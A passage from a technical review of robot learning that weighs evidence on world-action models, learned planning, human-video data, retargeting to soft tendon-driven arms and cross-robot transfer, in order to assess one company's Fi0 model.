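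Contact is especially hard to predict because a tiny difference can change the outcome. If a gripper opens to 4 cm around a 3 cm cube, it has 5 mm to spare on each side. An error of 4 mm makes no difference, while an error of 6 mm puts a finger on top of the cube. Ahmed and colleagues show an example in which the predicted images keep a banana close to the gripper, but the actual movement in the simulator pushes it away.

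Camera images also leave out much of what determines a contact, such as how hard the fingers press. The survey *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026) describes models that add touch or sound to supply some of this missing information. A soft arm needs good contact prediction along its whole length as well as at the gripper. A03 can tip the bowl over by leaning on the rim, even when its gripper is well clear of the bowl.

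### Searching for an action with a learned model

V-JEPA 2-AC, from Meta, is a good test of model predictive control with a learned f. Assran and colleagues first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They kept the encoder fixed and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a Franka arm, including failed attempts. The predictor outputs vectors that describe the next image, not the image itself, so it doesn't have to predict every visual detail, such as the pattern on a tablecloth.

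The robot receives its goal as a picture. For each possible action a, the planner calculates

E(a) = ‖f(z, q, a) − g‖₁

where z is the description of the current image, q gives the position of the arm's tip and gripper, and g is the description of the goal picture. The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences, so a low E means that the predicted result looks like the goal. The planner tries 800 random actions, keeps the best ones, draws another 800 from around them and repeats this for ten rounds. The arm then makes one movement, and the search starts again.

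Assran and colleagues tested the model on Franka arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, and ran ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a policy they fine-tuned on the full dataset from which the 62 hours came.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasping a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasping a box | 0% | 25% |
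| Moving a held cup | 15% | 75% |
| Moving a held box | 70% | 75% |
| Picking up and placing a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Picking up and placing a box | 10% | 65% |

The model always reached a position in free space but usually failed to grasp the box, which required opening the fingers to the right width. This fits the general difficulty with contact. Each success rate comes from only 20 trials, and the rates for picking up and placing are oddly higher than those for grasping alone, so the exact values deserve little weight. The gap to Octo is still large on most tasks.

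Re-planning made up for some fairly inaccurate predictions. In one reaching task, the correct movement was 10 cm to one side, but the planner gave its best score to a movement of about 5 cm. Executing a whole plan on that basis would leave the arm well short of the target, but the arm can still get there if it moves 5 cm, looks again and moves further.

For longer tasks, such as picking up and placing an object, the researchers supplied separate pictures of the object in the gripper, near its destination and at its destination, and the system switched between them after a fixed number of steps. They also adjusted the camera by hand until they found a position that worked, because the model has to infer from the image which way the arm's "left" points, and the robot's base is often out of view. Fi0 could avoid some of this difficulty if its Embodiment Graph includes the camera's position.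 Both test arms were of the same type as the one in the training recordings, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the model would perform on a new body.

### Predicting the scene and the action together

Search is slow, and some newer systems do without it. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, describe DreamZero, a model from NVIDIA that generates a short video of the near future together with the actions that should produce it. They call this type of system a world-action model. In slightly simplified form, it splits the problem in two:

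p(video, action | past) = p(video | past) × p(action | past, video)

The first factor predicts what should happen next, given the instruction and what the cameras have recorded. The second gives the movement that would make it happen. One network learns both, starting from a model that had already learned from internet video how objects usually move.

Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero on about 500 hours of recordings of AgiBot G1, a two-armed robot on wheels, and tested it in unfamiliar places with unfamiliar objects. On types of task that were in the training data, it completed 62.2 per cent of the work, compared with 27.4 per cent for the best VLA. On ten new tasks, such as untying shoelaces, the figures were 39.5 and 16.3 per cent. Each figure is an average over 80 attempts. DreamZero did better even though the VLAs were trained on the same 500 hours plus thousands of hours of data from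 other robots.

DreamZero also adapted to another robot, the YAM, after further training on 55 recordings of 11 tasks, about 30 minutes in total. It could then follow instructions involving objects absent from those recordings, including pumpkins and teddy bears. Ye and colleagues give examples of this but no success rate. Both robots have two arms with simple two-finger grippers, and the researchers suggest that this similarity helped. The further training changed the model's parameters, whereas Fi0 is supposed to work on a new body within the range it has learned without such changes.

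Another experiment used video without any recorded actions. Twenty minutes of video of YAM doing nine new tasks raised AgiBot's average progress on those tasks from 38.3 to 55.4 per cent, and 12 minutes of video of people doing them raised it to 54.3 per cent. Each figure has a standard error of 8 to 10 percentage points, so neither gain is conclusive alone. If the gains hold up, a model can learn what should happen from one body and how to make it happen from another. Fi0 depends on much the same separation.

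A soft arm would be a harder case for this method. Ye and colleagues expect robots with more degrees of freedom to need more practice data, and robots that resemble people to benefit more from human video. A01 has only two degrees of freedom, so it should need less practice data. But neither A01 nor A03 looks much like a human arm, and internet video contains few things that bend like them.

Most of DreamZero's failures began with a wrong video. The robot accurately carried out the movement in the video even when the movement was bad, because the system didn't compare it with alternatives. MAWA is supposed to make that comparison.

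### Does choosing between candidates help?

*Cosmos Policy* (2026), a paper from NVIDIA and Stanford, describes the closest real-robot equivalent of Fi0's loop. The policy proposes several actions, a second copy of the model predicts the result of each, and the robot executes the one with the highest predicted value. To make its estimates more reliable, the system makes three predictions for each action and five value estimates for each prediction.

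The researchers tested the method on two difficult tasks for a two-armed robot, collecting scattered candies in a bowl and putting a candy in a resealable bag. When the robot started from difficult positions, planning raised its average score by 12.5 points. Planning required additional training on 648 recorded attempts, because the original model had learned only from successful demonstrations and could fail to predict that the gripper would lose hold of the bag's slider. Afterward, the model predicted such slips more accurately. This suggests that recordings of A03 dropping things may be as useful for training Fi0 as recordings of its successes.

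Estimating an action's value without predicting the next state worked less well in the same tests. This supports having a separate WDM, at least when there is little data.

Results in simulation are less encouraging. In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) took the same policy at 48 points in four kitchen tasks and generated 16 candidates at each. They tried every candidate from the same starting state, then let the policy finish the task. Choosing at random would have succeeded 68.9 per cent of the time, choosing by the model's own value estimate 66.7 per cent, and always choosing the best candidate 79.2 per cent. In a second test, which covered 64 points from all stages of the tasks, the same three methods would have succeeded 50.2, 51.6 and 59.4 per cent of the time.

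One reason is that the choice often made no difference. At 42 of the 48 points, either all 16 candidates succeeded or all 16 failed. *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which also used Cosmos Policy in simulated kitchens, reports that every candidate had the same outcome in 82 per cent of 263 situations. Selecting by predicted value did 1.66 percentage points worse than selecting at random.

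These findings are consistent with the gain on the real robot, which came from difficult starting positions and a model with extra training on its own attempts. They show that a selector needs candidates with different outcomes as well as good predictions. Numerically different movements are not enough. When Yuan and colleagues picked candidates that were further apart, the best possible success rate stayed the same. A soft arm with three segments might offer more useful alternatives, since bulging to the left of a jug has a different result from bulging into it. A01, with its two bend angles, will often have only one sensible path.

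Ahmed and colleagues had better results with WISE. With four candidates per decision, it raised the success rate of NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Edge in a simulated test from 3 of 50 attempts to 12 of 50. On another simulated benchmark, it raised DreamZero's success rate from 75.1 to 78.3 per cent over 2,000 attempts. The gain was larger for Cosmos 3 Edge, which failed more often and so had more room to improve. Selecting on task progress alone gave 10 of 50 in the first test, so the evidence that several criteria work better than one is still weak.

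### Whether to predict at run time

Some researchers question whether a robot needs to predict the future while it is working. *Fast-WAM* (2026) describes a model that learns to predict video during training but skips this step when it controls a robot. The model remained competitive with versions that predicted the future first, while removing video prediction from training hurt performance much more. Learning to predict video may therefore help a model learn how objects generally move, even if it makes no predictions while controlling the robot.

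*iWAM* (2026) found that this shortcut works in familiar settings, where a model of the Fast-WAM type did as well as one that predicted the future. On new tasks and in new environments, it fell well behind. Fi0 is meant for those conditions, which is an argument for using the WDM despite the extra resources it needs.

E0.5, a model from the Chinese company X-Era AI, provides some evidence on the other side. It learns to predict the future three-dimensional layout of a scene but generates no such prediction at run time. According to 机器之心's *以未来几何推演物理交互，X-Era AI拓元智慧开源原生4D世界动作模型E0.5，真机大幅超越π0.5* (2026), it succeeded in 85.0 per cent of trials on one robot and 88.3 per cent on another, 13.3 and 26.7 percentage points more than π0.5. On harder versions of the tasks, with unfamiliar objects and positions, it succeeded in 73.3 and 76.7 per cent. But π0.5 is a VLA, so the comparison doesn't show how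 much better E0.5 might have done with predictions at run time. None of these three systems tests MAWA's main purpose, which is to reject a bad action in favour of a better one.

### The cost of delay

At its top speed of 1.17 m/s, A03's tip travels about 12 cm in a tenth of a second, nearly a quarter of the arm's length. The controller can predict most of that movement because it sent the commands, but it can't predict that someone will put a hand in the way. If Fi0 took 150 milliseconds to respond and the tip could travel no more than 1 cm in that time, the tip could move no faster than about 7 cm/s.

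Planning with learned models often takes much longer than that. V-JEPA 2-AC needed 16 seconds per action, and a planner that generated video needed four minutes per action with a tenth as many samples. Cosmos Policy took about 5 seconds to plan a movement lasting 2 seconds. With only four candidates, WISE made simulated runs take about three and a half times as long. Running the candidates in parallel saves time but requires more processors, which is awkward for a company that wants its models to run on the robot itself.

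Liu and colleagues found that a complete calculation in Cosmos Policy took 1.24 seconds, including 0.43 seconds to turn predicted vectors back into images. The WDM could skip that step if it predicts positions and contacts without drawing them. Other changes may save less time than expected. Removing 48 per cent of the arithmetic in the main network made the complete calculation only 1.15 times as fast, because other parts took as long as before.

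Ye and colleagues cut DreamZero's delay from 5.7 seconds to 150 milliseconds, using two data-centre processors and a version of the model that needs fewer calculation steps. This version completed 74 per cent of a table-clearing task, while one that took 350 milliseconds completed 83 per cent. They also let the robot continue its last set of actions, which covers 1.6 seconds, while the model calculates the next. This keeps the movement smooth but doesn't help if the scene changes in the meantime. A03 would need a separate, faster controller that can stop it after an unexpected contact without waiting for the WDM to finish a new rollout.

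## Where the training data comes from

Feagine names three sources of training data for Fi0. The first is recordings of people doing ordinary manual work while wearing the Ego headband. The second is movement records from other robots, including common rigid arms (Franka, UR and xArm), humanoids, mobile platforms and drones. The third is records of what happened when Feagine's own soft arms carried out tasks. Only the third source contains the movements of a real soft arm, and each record takes up an arm's time. Headband recordings require no robot, so Feagine can collect them much faster. It can then convert them into movements for soft arms.

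### The Ego headband

According to Feagine, the headband has six colour cameras, each recording 30 images a second, and an IMU that measures head movement. It weighs 300 g, runs on external power and stores three hours of recording, which the user copies to a USB drive. Each camera exposes its whole image at once, so a fast-moving hand doesn't look slanted. All the sensors share one clock, so software can match images taken at the same moment. A hand moving at 1 m/s travels 3.3 cm between two images, so combining images from different moments would put it in the wrong place.

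The cameras form three stereo pairs. The software calculates how far away a fingertip is from the shift d, in pixels, between its positions in the two images of a pair:

Z = fb/d

Here f is the focal length in pixels and b is the distance between the two cameras. An error of δ pixels in the shift changes the calculated distance Z by about Z²δ/(fb). Feagine reports calibration errors of 0.55 to 0.68 pixels for the three pairs. Assuming f is 600 pixels and b is 6 cm, an error of 0.6 pixels changes a calculated distance of 50 cm by about 4 mm, which would be accurate enough for picking up a 3 cm cube. The error is probably larger in real use, because a fingertip half hidden behind a cube is harder for software to locate than a calibration target.

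Each finished recording, which Feagine calls an "Episode", contains the video, the head's movement, each hand's path in three dimensions, and labels for contacts, stages of the task and the meaning of each action. The headband's specifications list no touch sensor, so the contact labels presumably come from the images. Software checks each episode for hidden hands, drift, sudden jumps in the path and inconsistent labels, and a person also reviews it. Feagine keeps an episode only if the video is complete, the timestamps match, the hands stay visible and the paths have no gaps. The paths must also stay aligned with the images when the software projects them back onto them.

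The reviewer sees a hand skeleton that Feagine draws over the video from the three-dimensional path. Feagine notes that the skeleton and the path differ by almost nothing, but this is not evidence that the path is accurate, because the skeleton is drawn from it. The reviewer therefore has to compare the skeleton with the real hand in the video.

Strict checks also affect which tasks remain in the data. Hands disappear from view most often inside cupboards, bags and machines, the cramped places where a soft arm is most useful.

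### From a hand to a soft arm

The conversion starts by reducing the hand to a gripper. *DemoDiffusion* (2025) describes one simple method. The wrist gives the gripper's position, and the directions from the wrist to the thumb and fingers give its orientation. The distance between the thumb tip and the average position of the other fingertips gives its opening, unless that distance is less than 80 per cent of the gripper's widest opening, in which case the gripper closes fully. For a gripper that opens to 8 cm, the limit is 6.4 cm, so it grips a 3 cm cube firmly but barely presses on a 7 cm box, where it only copies the width of the hand's grip. Records from a Franka arm with a gripper can skip this step.

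The software then has to find a shape of the soft arm that puts its tip in the right place. For each moment t, it can search for the bend angles q that minimise

‖p(q) − pₜ‖² + α·ψ(q)² + β‖q − qₜ₋₁‖²

The symbols have the following meanings:

- p(q) is the tip position for the angles q, according to the constant-curvature formulas, and pₜ is the recorded position.
- ψ(q) is the angle between the direction of the arm's tip and the recorded direction.
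- qₜ₋₁ is the solution for the previous moment. The last term keeps the arm from jumping between two very different shapes that reach the same point.
- α and β set how much the direction and the smoothness count.

*Crossing the Human-Robot Embodiment Gap with Sim-to-Real RL using One Human Demonstration* (2025) describes a similar search for a rigid arm with a four-fingered hand. For the pose just before the task begins, the solver generates 100 solutions and picks the best one that avoids collisions. Each later search starts from the previous solution. A final step smooths the movement and keeps the joints within their speed limits.

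The software then discards any recording the arm can't follow because the path is out of reach, requires too sharp a bend or would push the arm through an object. It can also repeat the search in a simulator such as MuJoCo or SAPIEN for arms with different lengths, numbers of segments and mountings.

### Many examples for A03 and none for A01

In the earlier demonstration, a person lifts the cube 15 cm and carries it 30 cm to the bowl, and their hand might point straight down throughout. A01 can't choose the direction of its tip separately from its position, so it can't move at all if its gripper has to keep pointing down.

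Allowing some tilt hardly helps. If A01 hangs from a support and its gripper may tilt by up to 20 degrees, the tip can move 2.1 cm to either side and rise about 2 mm, so the cube would not clear the rim of the bowl. A moving base could carry A01 along the path, but then the base would do nearly all the moving, and the example would contain little information about bending.

A03 needs only five of its six adjustable numbers to place its gripper and keep it pointing down. Suppose it has three equal segments and stands upright with its base 7.4 cm above the cube. Bending the segments by 72, 70 and 38 degrees, in order from the base, brings the tip down to the cube at a distance of 29.5 cm. Changing the bends to 38, 70 and 72 degrees lifts the cube about 15 cm at the same distance. Rotating all three bends 61 degrees around the vertical axis then moves the cube to a point 30 cm away. The cube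 travels along an arc, which doesn't affect the task.

One recording can therefore produce many examples for A03. If the software tries 20 positions of the base, five values of the spare number and ten arm lengths, it has 1,000 candidates, and even if nine in ten fail, 100 remain. But they all contain the same cube and the same grasp, so the conversion adds variety in bodies, not in tasks.

In *ManiSoft*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a comparable pipeline for a simulated soft arm. Simple rules set a series of gripper positions for each task, and a trained controller moved the arm from one to the next. The controller succeeded on 54 of 100 random samples, which suggests that converting gripper positions into arm movements can waste many attempts. The finished dataset had 6,300 scenes, each with a movement to learn from. Of three policies, OpenVLA-OFT did best in cluttered scenes,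 succeeding in 27 per cent of attempts, compared with 30 per cent in tidy scenes.

Some of the failures are directly relevant to Feagine's method. The policy sometimes stretched the arm straight toward an object and hit an obstacle instead of bending around it. A path for the gripper doesn't specify where the rest of the arm should go, and a person's forearm is a poor guide for an A03. The converted examples will include useful detours only if the scenes contain obstacles and the search prefers arm shapes that stay clear of them. Other failures occurred because the policies had to judge the arm's shape from images alone. Fi0 has an advantage here because it receives the shape as an input.

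### What the conversion loses

A recorded path contains no forces, so the converted examples can't teach Fi0 how hard to grip. *Functional Force-Aware Retargeting from Virtual Human Demos to Soft Robot Policies* describes a method that accounts for contact and force when transferring human demonstrations to a soft, air-powered robot hand. People demonstrate the tasks in virtual reality, where software can calculate the forces that a camera would miss. The method's controller reduced the error in following fingertip paths by up to 55 per cent, and the resulting policies succeeded more often than those based on geometry alone. Feagine's headband records real objects, so Feagine would need another source of force data.

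Contacts can also change in the conversion. A person's palm may steady the cube while the fingers close, but a two-finger gripper has no palm. OmniRetarget, a method for humanoid robots, is designed to preserve the relationships between the body, the objects and the ground instead of copying the pose. It won two best-paper awards at the robotics conference ICRA in 2026, according to IEEE RAS's *Lujie Yang on Teaching Humanoid Robots by Preserving Interactions*. Feagine's contact labels could serve a similar purpose if the search had to keep each contact but could change the rest of the path.

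The arm may also be too slow. A smooth hand movement of 30 cm in 0.4 seconds reaches a top speed of about 1.4 m/s, above A03's 1.17 m/s. Slowing the movement to about half a second works for moving a cube, but slowing a shake or a toss changes the result.

Finally, the images still show a human hand, while the robot's cameras will show a soft arm. The Cross-view World Encoder is supposed to compensate for this difference. A developer can also replace the hand with a rendered arm, but the rendering has to show how the arm sags and which objects it hides.

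### Simulated arms and real ones

MuJoCo simulates rigid bodies, so a soft arm has to become a chain of short rigid links with springs between them. Shentu, Baldassini and colleagues (2026), in *Do Rigid-Body Simulators Dream of Soft Robots?*, worked out how stiff each spring should be:

k = EI/l

Here l is the length of arm that one joint represents, E is the stiffness of the backbone's material, and I depends on the backbone's thickness. Halving l doubles k, so the whole arm stays equally stiff however many links it has. With 50 links, the distance between the simulated tip and the position predicted by a more exact theory averaged at most 0.2 per cent of the arm's length.

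A real arm was harder for the simulator to match. The researchers recorded how a 19 cm arm with three segments responded to its tendons, then adjusted the simulator to fit. The tip error was still 7.7 mm, or 4.1 per cent of the arm's length, partly because the simulator left out tendon friction and hysteresis. The same percentage of A03's length would be about 2 cm.

Even so, policies trained only in this simulator worked on the real arm. The researchers steered the simulated arm through 50 demonstrations of each of two tasks: wrapping around a cylinder and dropping it in a bin, and flipping a light switch from behind a wall. The policies succeeded in 73 per cent of simulated attempts at each task. On the real arm, they succeeded in 16 of 21 attempts at the first task and 18 of 23 at the second. As the researchers suggest, the arm's softness probably absorbed some of the error.

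This is the most encouraging evidence for Feagine's plan because it comes from a real tendon-driven arm with the same number of segments as A03. But the soft arm was mounted on a Franka arm, which handled the large movements, and an optical tracker supplied the target's position. The policies used no camera images, so the tests didn't show whether performance would drop because of differences between simulated and real images.

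Data from real robots can correct a simulator where its equations are least accurate. *Tendon Force Modeling for Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) compares two simulations of a tendon-driven finger. With an idealised tendon force, the fingertip was off by 14.6 mm. A network trained on real data reduced the error to 8.6 mm because it accounted for friction and motor behaviour. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (2026), a network learned how a real arm's artificial muscles and tendons respond, and an ordinary simulator handled the rest. Policies trained entirely in that simulation then played table tennis on the real arm.

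Feagine could use the records from its soft arms in the same way, but those records would need to include the arm's measured shape and load as well as its motor positions. Feagine also wants to learn from failures, contacts and recoveries, which show the effects of a slip or collision that converted hand paths can't show.

### How much real data is enough

Investors in Feagine, who profit if the company succeeds, have said that a small amount of real data is enough. Their claim is fairly plausible for one arm and a few tasks. Su and colleagues needed only a small set of demonstrations to adapt a VLA to Embuddy, and Shentu and colleagues used real data only to calibrate their simulator. Training a general model for many bodies is a much larger job, and the best-documented example of 2026 used a great deal of real data.

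*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a VLA first trained on more than 100,000 hours of recordings made without a robot. People performed tasks using hand-held grippers with cameras attached, a method known as UMI (Universal Manipulation Interface). The recordings came from more than 1,700 environments, according to The Decoder's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats bigger models*. A second stage of training used about 10,000 hours of data, including over 7,200 hours from Xiaomi's own two-armed and mobile robots, over 1,000 hours from the hand-held grippers, and some public datasets.

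To combine these sources, Xiaomi expressed every arm movement relative to the gripper's current position and lined up the axes of all the grippers, so "forward" has the same numbers on every device. This works for robots that can move a gripper freely, but A01 couldn't carry out most of these commands.

Xiaomi tested how much the robot-free data helped by training versions of the model on different amounts of it, up to about 20,000 hours. Each version then went through the same second stage and attempted four household tasks in unfamiliar places.

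| Hours of hand-held data | Success on real robots |
|---|---|
| 0 | 26% |
| 2,500 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 69% |
| 20,000 | 75% |

Robot-free recordings help, and the first few thousand hours help most. But every version also learned from real robots, so the experiment doesn't show how little robot data would be enough. Xiaomi calls its share of real-robot data "modest", but 7,200 hours is equivalent to running one robot eight hours a day for 900 days. After this training, the model needed much less data to learn new tasks. With 36 hours of data for four new tasks, it succeeded in 75 per cent of attempts, compared with 40 per cent for π0.5.

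*HiFi-UMI* (2026) reports a similar reduction in the number of task examples needed. A model trained on 4,000 hours of hand-held recordings and then on 800 examples of a task did better than one trained on four times as many examples without the recordings.

Hand-held grippers make the conversion much easier than Feagine's headband does. In *RDT2* (2026), which used about 10,000 hours of data from such grippers, the Franka and UR5e test arms used the same gripper that people had held during recording. The researchers also started each arm in a position that reproduced the recording device's usual view. Recordings of bare hands have neither advantage, but they let people work naturally, and wearing a headband takes less effort than using a pair of grippers.

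*UniWAM* (2026) lists a mixture closer to Feagine's, with about 5,070 hours of data from human hands and 4,960 hours from single-arm, two-armed and mobile robots. Feagine has not disclosed the size or make-up of Fi0's training set, as Darth Sahara notes in *Feagine представила Fi0* (2026). Collecting a similar amount of human data would be feasible. If 100 people each filled a headband's three hours of storage every day, they would record 5,000 hours in 17 days and 100,000 hours in about 11 months. Collecting thousands of hours from soft arms would be harder, because someone has to steer each arm or reset the scene after each attempt.

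## What tests of other systems show about transfer between robots

Recordings from soft arms will probably remain scarce, so Fi0 has to learn most of its tasks from other bodies. Researchers have tested this kind of transfer many times, but they use "transfer" for at least four different results, which differ in what data the model learned from before the test.

| Result | Training data before the test |
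|---|---|
| Pooled training | The test robot doing the task, plus data from other robots |
| Skill transfer | Another robot doing the task, and the test robot doing other tasks |
| Adaptation | Other robots, then a limited amount of data from the test robot |
| Zero-shot control | Other robots only |

The term "zero-shot", meaning without examples, can be misleading. The *HoloBrain-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) uses it for moving five tasks from the Piper arm to the similar Piper-X. The model had no recordings of the Piper-X doing those tasks, but it had learned other tasks on that arm, so in the table's terms this is skill transfer. Moving a task from Feagine's A02 arm to its A03 would also be skill transfer if the training data includes recordings from both. A customer who attached a 70 cm arm that Fi0 had never controlled would need zero-shot control.

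Success rates from different papers are hard to compare directly. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that the systems differ in how much data they have from the target robot and in how they control it. Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable.

### Pooled training

In 2023, researchers from 21 institutions combined recordings from 22 robots into Open X-Embodiment, a dataset covering 527 skills. RT-1-X, a policy trained on this data, did better than the original method in four of five cases where a robot had little data of its own, according to *Physical AI*. Where a robot already had plenty of data, RT-1-X did no better than RT-1, an earlier policy trained for that robot alone. π0 followed in October 2024, trained on data from seven robot set-ups, including two-armed and mobile robots.

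Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a more controlled test with three robots: ALOHA's two light arms, a pair of Franka arms, and the humanoid Apollo. One model controls all three without separate fine-tuning. The researchers compared versions trained on a single robot's data, on all three robots' data, and on the same pooled data with a training method called Motion Transfer. This method is meant to help the model find what movements on different robots have in common, though the main text describes its purpose more than how it works.

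The researchers alternated between the versions on the same robot, so a change in conditions such as lighting would affect them all about equally. The tests included unfamiliar backgrounds, reworded instructions, new starting positions and new tasks in new surroundings. Adding the other robots' data generally improved the scores, and Motion Transfer improved them further.

These results support pooling as a way to use data efficiently. They provide little evidence about whether A03 could do a task that only another robot had practised, because a pooled model can improve simply by learning to recognise more objects or instructions.

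### Skill transfer

In a separate test, the same researchers gave each robot tasks for which only another robot had supplied data. Models trained on a single robot did poorly. With pooled data and Motion Transfer, ALOHA and the Franka arms could each do tasks recorded only on the other, and Apollo could do some tasks recorded only on ALOHA.

The gains varied with how much data each robot already had. ALOHA had a large dataset, and adding the other robots' data helped it little without Motion Transfer. The Franka arms had a moderate amount and benefited from both the added data and Motion Transfer. Apollo had the least data and gained the most from the other robots' data, but Motion Transfer added less. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* suggests that Motion Transfer works less well when bodies differ more. That is plausible, but Apollo has both the most unusual body and the smallest dataset of the three,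 so the experiment can't show whether its body or its lack of data limited the benefit.

Even between rigid arms, data from another robot usually helps less than data from the robot itself. Kareer and colleagues recorded 400 demonstrations of a UR5 arm clearing a table, 7.45 hours in total, and tested whether they helped an ARX robot do the same task. The demonstrations improved the ARX's performance, but less than data from the ARX itself did.

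The best evidence for skill transfer comes from π0.7, the newest model on Physical Intelligence's list in October 2026. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) tested the model and two earlier ones on tasks that the test robot had never done in training. They used a small robot with two light arms, and the UR5e, a much longer and heavier industrial arm. Both robots appeared in the training data with other tasks.

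| Task | Robot that supplied the data | Robot in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | Several types | Small two-armed robot | π0.5, π0.6 and π0.7 all did well |
| Putting a bag in a backpack, organising food containers | Two UR5e arms | Small two-armed robot | π0.6 and π0.7 did well, π0.5 poorly |
| Putting a shirt in a bag | Small two-armed robot | One UR5e arm | π0.7 did far better than the earlier models |
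| Folding a shirt | Small two-armed robot | Two UR5e arms | π0.7 succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts |

All three models look capable on the table-setting task, but the differences between them grow as the robots' bodies become less alike. This suggests that results on an easy transfer test don't predict much about results on a hard one.

π0.7 also changed how it did some tasks. When people controlled the small robot, they used one arm to hold the bag open and the other to put the shirt in. The single UR5e had no second arm, but it was tall enough to lower the shirt into the bag from above, and π0.7 did this. In the folding task, people had usually tilted the small robot's grippers to press the cloth against the table. On the UR5e, π0.7 used a vertical grasp, which suits the position of the longer arms better. Feagine wants the same ability from Fi0 when a task moves from an arm with one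 segment to an arm with three.

To put the 80 per cent in context, the researchers asked ten of their most experienced operators to fold shirts by remote control of the UR5e. The operators averaged 375 hours of practice across all robots, but none had folded a shirt on this one. Each made three attempts without a warm-up. They succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time. On average, they completed 90.9 per cent of the steps, compared with 85.6 per cent for π0.7. With about 30 human attempts, the operators' true success rate could be between roughly 63 and 90 per cent, so the test shows only that the model is in the same range. People would also probably improve after a day of practice on the new arms.

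Part of the improvement came from images of intermediate goals. A second model generates an image of how the scene should look shortly afterwards, with the UR5e's own grippers holding the cloth, and π0.7 chooses movements that lead there. The World Dynamics Model in Fi0 has a similar role, but it would predict the result of a proposed action rather than generate a goal. Each set of images took 1.25 seconds to generate on four data-centre processors, although the robot could keep moving meanwhile. For A03, such a model would also have to draw a soft arm in a shape that the arm could take.

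When Ai, Amin and colleagues compared commanding the gripper's position with commanding the joint angles on their earlier models, they found no clear advantage in using gripper position. This gives some support to Feagine's view that robots don't need a common geometric space of actions. But both robots' arms in the shirt-folding test have six joints, so a joint command for one at least has the right number of entries for the other. A command for A02, by contrast, has two fewer entries than a command for A03.

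More generally, π0.7 often succeeded over 90 per cent of the time on familiar tasks, but 60 to 80 per cent on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. The researchers caution that their dataset is too large for them to always be certain a task is new. For instance, other recordings of the UR5e handling cloth could have helped with the shirts, even if none showed folding.

### Adaptation with data from the new robot

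Most companies that want to put a model on their own robot still fine-tune it. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) announced a service that lets customers upload recordings from their robot, fine-tune a model and run it over the internet. One partner, Actor, uses a Physical Intelligence model to control a wheel loader that scoops up material and loads it into a dump truck with nobody in the cab. Another partner, Almond, spent four days improving a model that its own two-armed robot uses to smooth metal parts.

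The wheel loader is a striking example because it has a bucket and wheels, while most robots in the training data have a gripper and a fixed base. These are customers' applications, not controlled tests, so they don't show how much of the skill came from earlier robots rather than the new recordings. The natural comparison would be a model trained from scratch on the same recordings.

The amount of data needed varies a lot. When Physical Intelligence released π0 publicly, it reported that 1 to 20 hours of data had been enough to fine-tune the model for various tasks on its own robots, but warned that π0 "may or may not work for you" on a different platform. DreamZero needed only about half an hour of recordings to move to a second two-armed robot, while X-VLA's developers collected 200 demonstrations of one task for a new arm.

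It may also matter when the model receives the new robot's data. *The Physical Intelligence Layer* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) reports results from Weave, a company whose robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat. Weave compared two fine-tuned versions of π0.6. For one, Physical Intelligence had also included Weave's data in the earlier, general stage of training. That version missed 42 per cent fewer grasps per load of laundry and needed human help half as often. Ultra, which packs online orders, also found that its robots packed faster when the general stage included its data.

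Both companies are commercial partners of Physical Intelligence, and the comparison covers only a few deployments. Still, it suggests that fine-tuning at the end doesn't get the full benefit of a robot's data. Feagine has an advantage over a company that buys a finished model because it can include data from its soft arms from the start of training.

### Zero-shot control

Researchers disagree about whether a model can control a new robot without any data from it. *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* (2026) calls this "impractically difficult" and studies adaptation from a few demonstrations instead. *KITE* claims only that VLAs trained on many robots don't transfer to bodies outside the range of their training. Several other experiments from 2026 succeeded with new robots, but mostly ones with bodies similar to those in the training data.

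*VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) describes a clear case of transfer between robots. The researchers fine-tuned a vision-language model on data from a UR3, an arm with six joints, then replaced the arm with a seven-jointed Flexiv and kept the scenes the same. The average success rate over six tasks was 63.9 per cent on the UR3 and 62.2 per cent on the Flexiv, and no task differed by more than 3.4 points. The percentages all fit 30 attempts per task, which would mean 115 successes out of 180 on the UR3 and 112 on the Flexiv.

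But the test removed most of the usual obstacles. The model output the position and angle of the gripper, and the new arm's controller calculated the joint movements. The researchers also left out the external camera, so changing the arm had little effect on the images. A seven-joint arm can usually put its gripper anywhere a six-joint arm with the same reach can, and its extra joint helps it avoid awkward poses. The policy could therefore control the Flexiv almost as if it were the UR3.

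Results in simulation were more mixed. In *Think Less, Act Early* (2026), policies trained on a Franka arm attempted the same kinds of household task on an xArm7, which also has seven joints. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 61.2 per cent of attempts at tasks with different layouts and 58.4 per cent at tasks with different objects, while π0 succeeded in 68.5 and 65.1 per cent. A method that first computes an internal summary of the task's progress reached 74.3 per cent on the different layouts. The paper attributes this to states such as "object is grasped" meaning the same on any arm. This explanation is close to Feagine's idea of skill tokens, but the experiment doesn't test it directly.

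A new gripper can disrupt a policy even if the arm moves correctly, because the gripper fills much of the wrist camera's image. In *Cloak*, Piseno, Tevet and Liu (2026) covered the gripper in the image with a mask calculated from the robot's known geometry. They varied the mask during training so that the policy would not depend on one outline. A VLA trained with a single two-finger gripper then worked with another gripper, another arm and a five-fingered hand. On a soft arm, software would have to update the mask from the arm's measured shape whenever part of the arm curved into view, and a measurement error would leave some of the arm uncovered.

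Dream Labs, a company founded by former NVIDIA researchers, makes the most ambitious commercial claim. Its *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) says that Dream-1, a world-action model, controls unfamiliar two-armed robots without demonstrations from them. The Chinese business outlet 第一财经 (Yicai) reports an average task score of 59 per cent in the company's own evaluation, in *机器人行业“鸡生蛋”难题，被前英伟达团队撕开一道口子* (2026).

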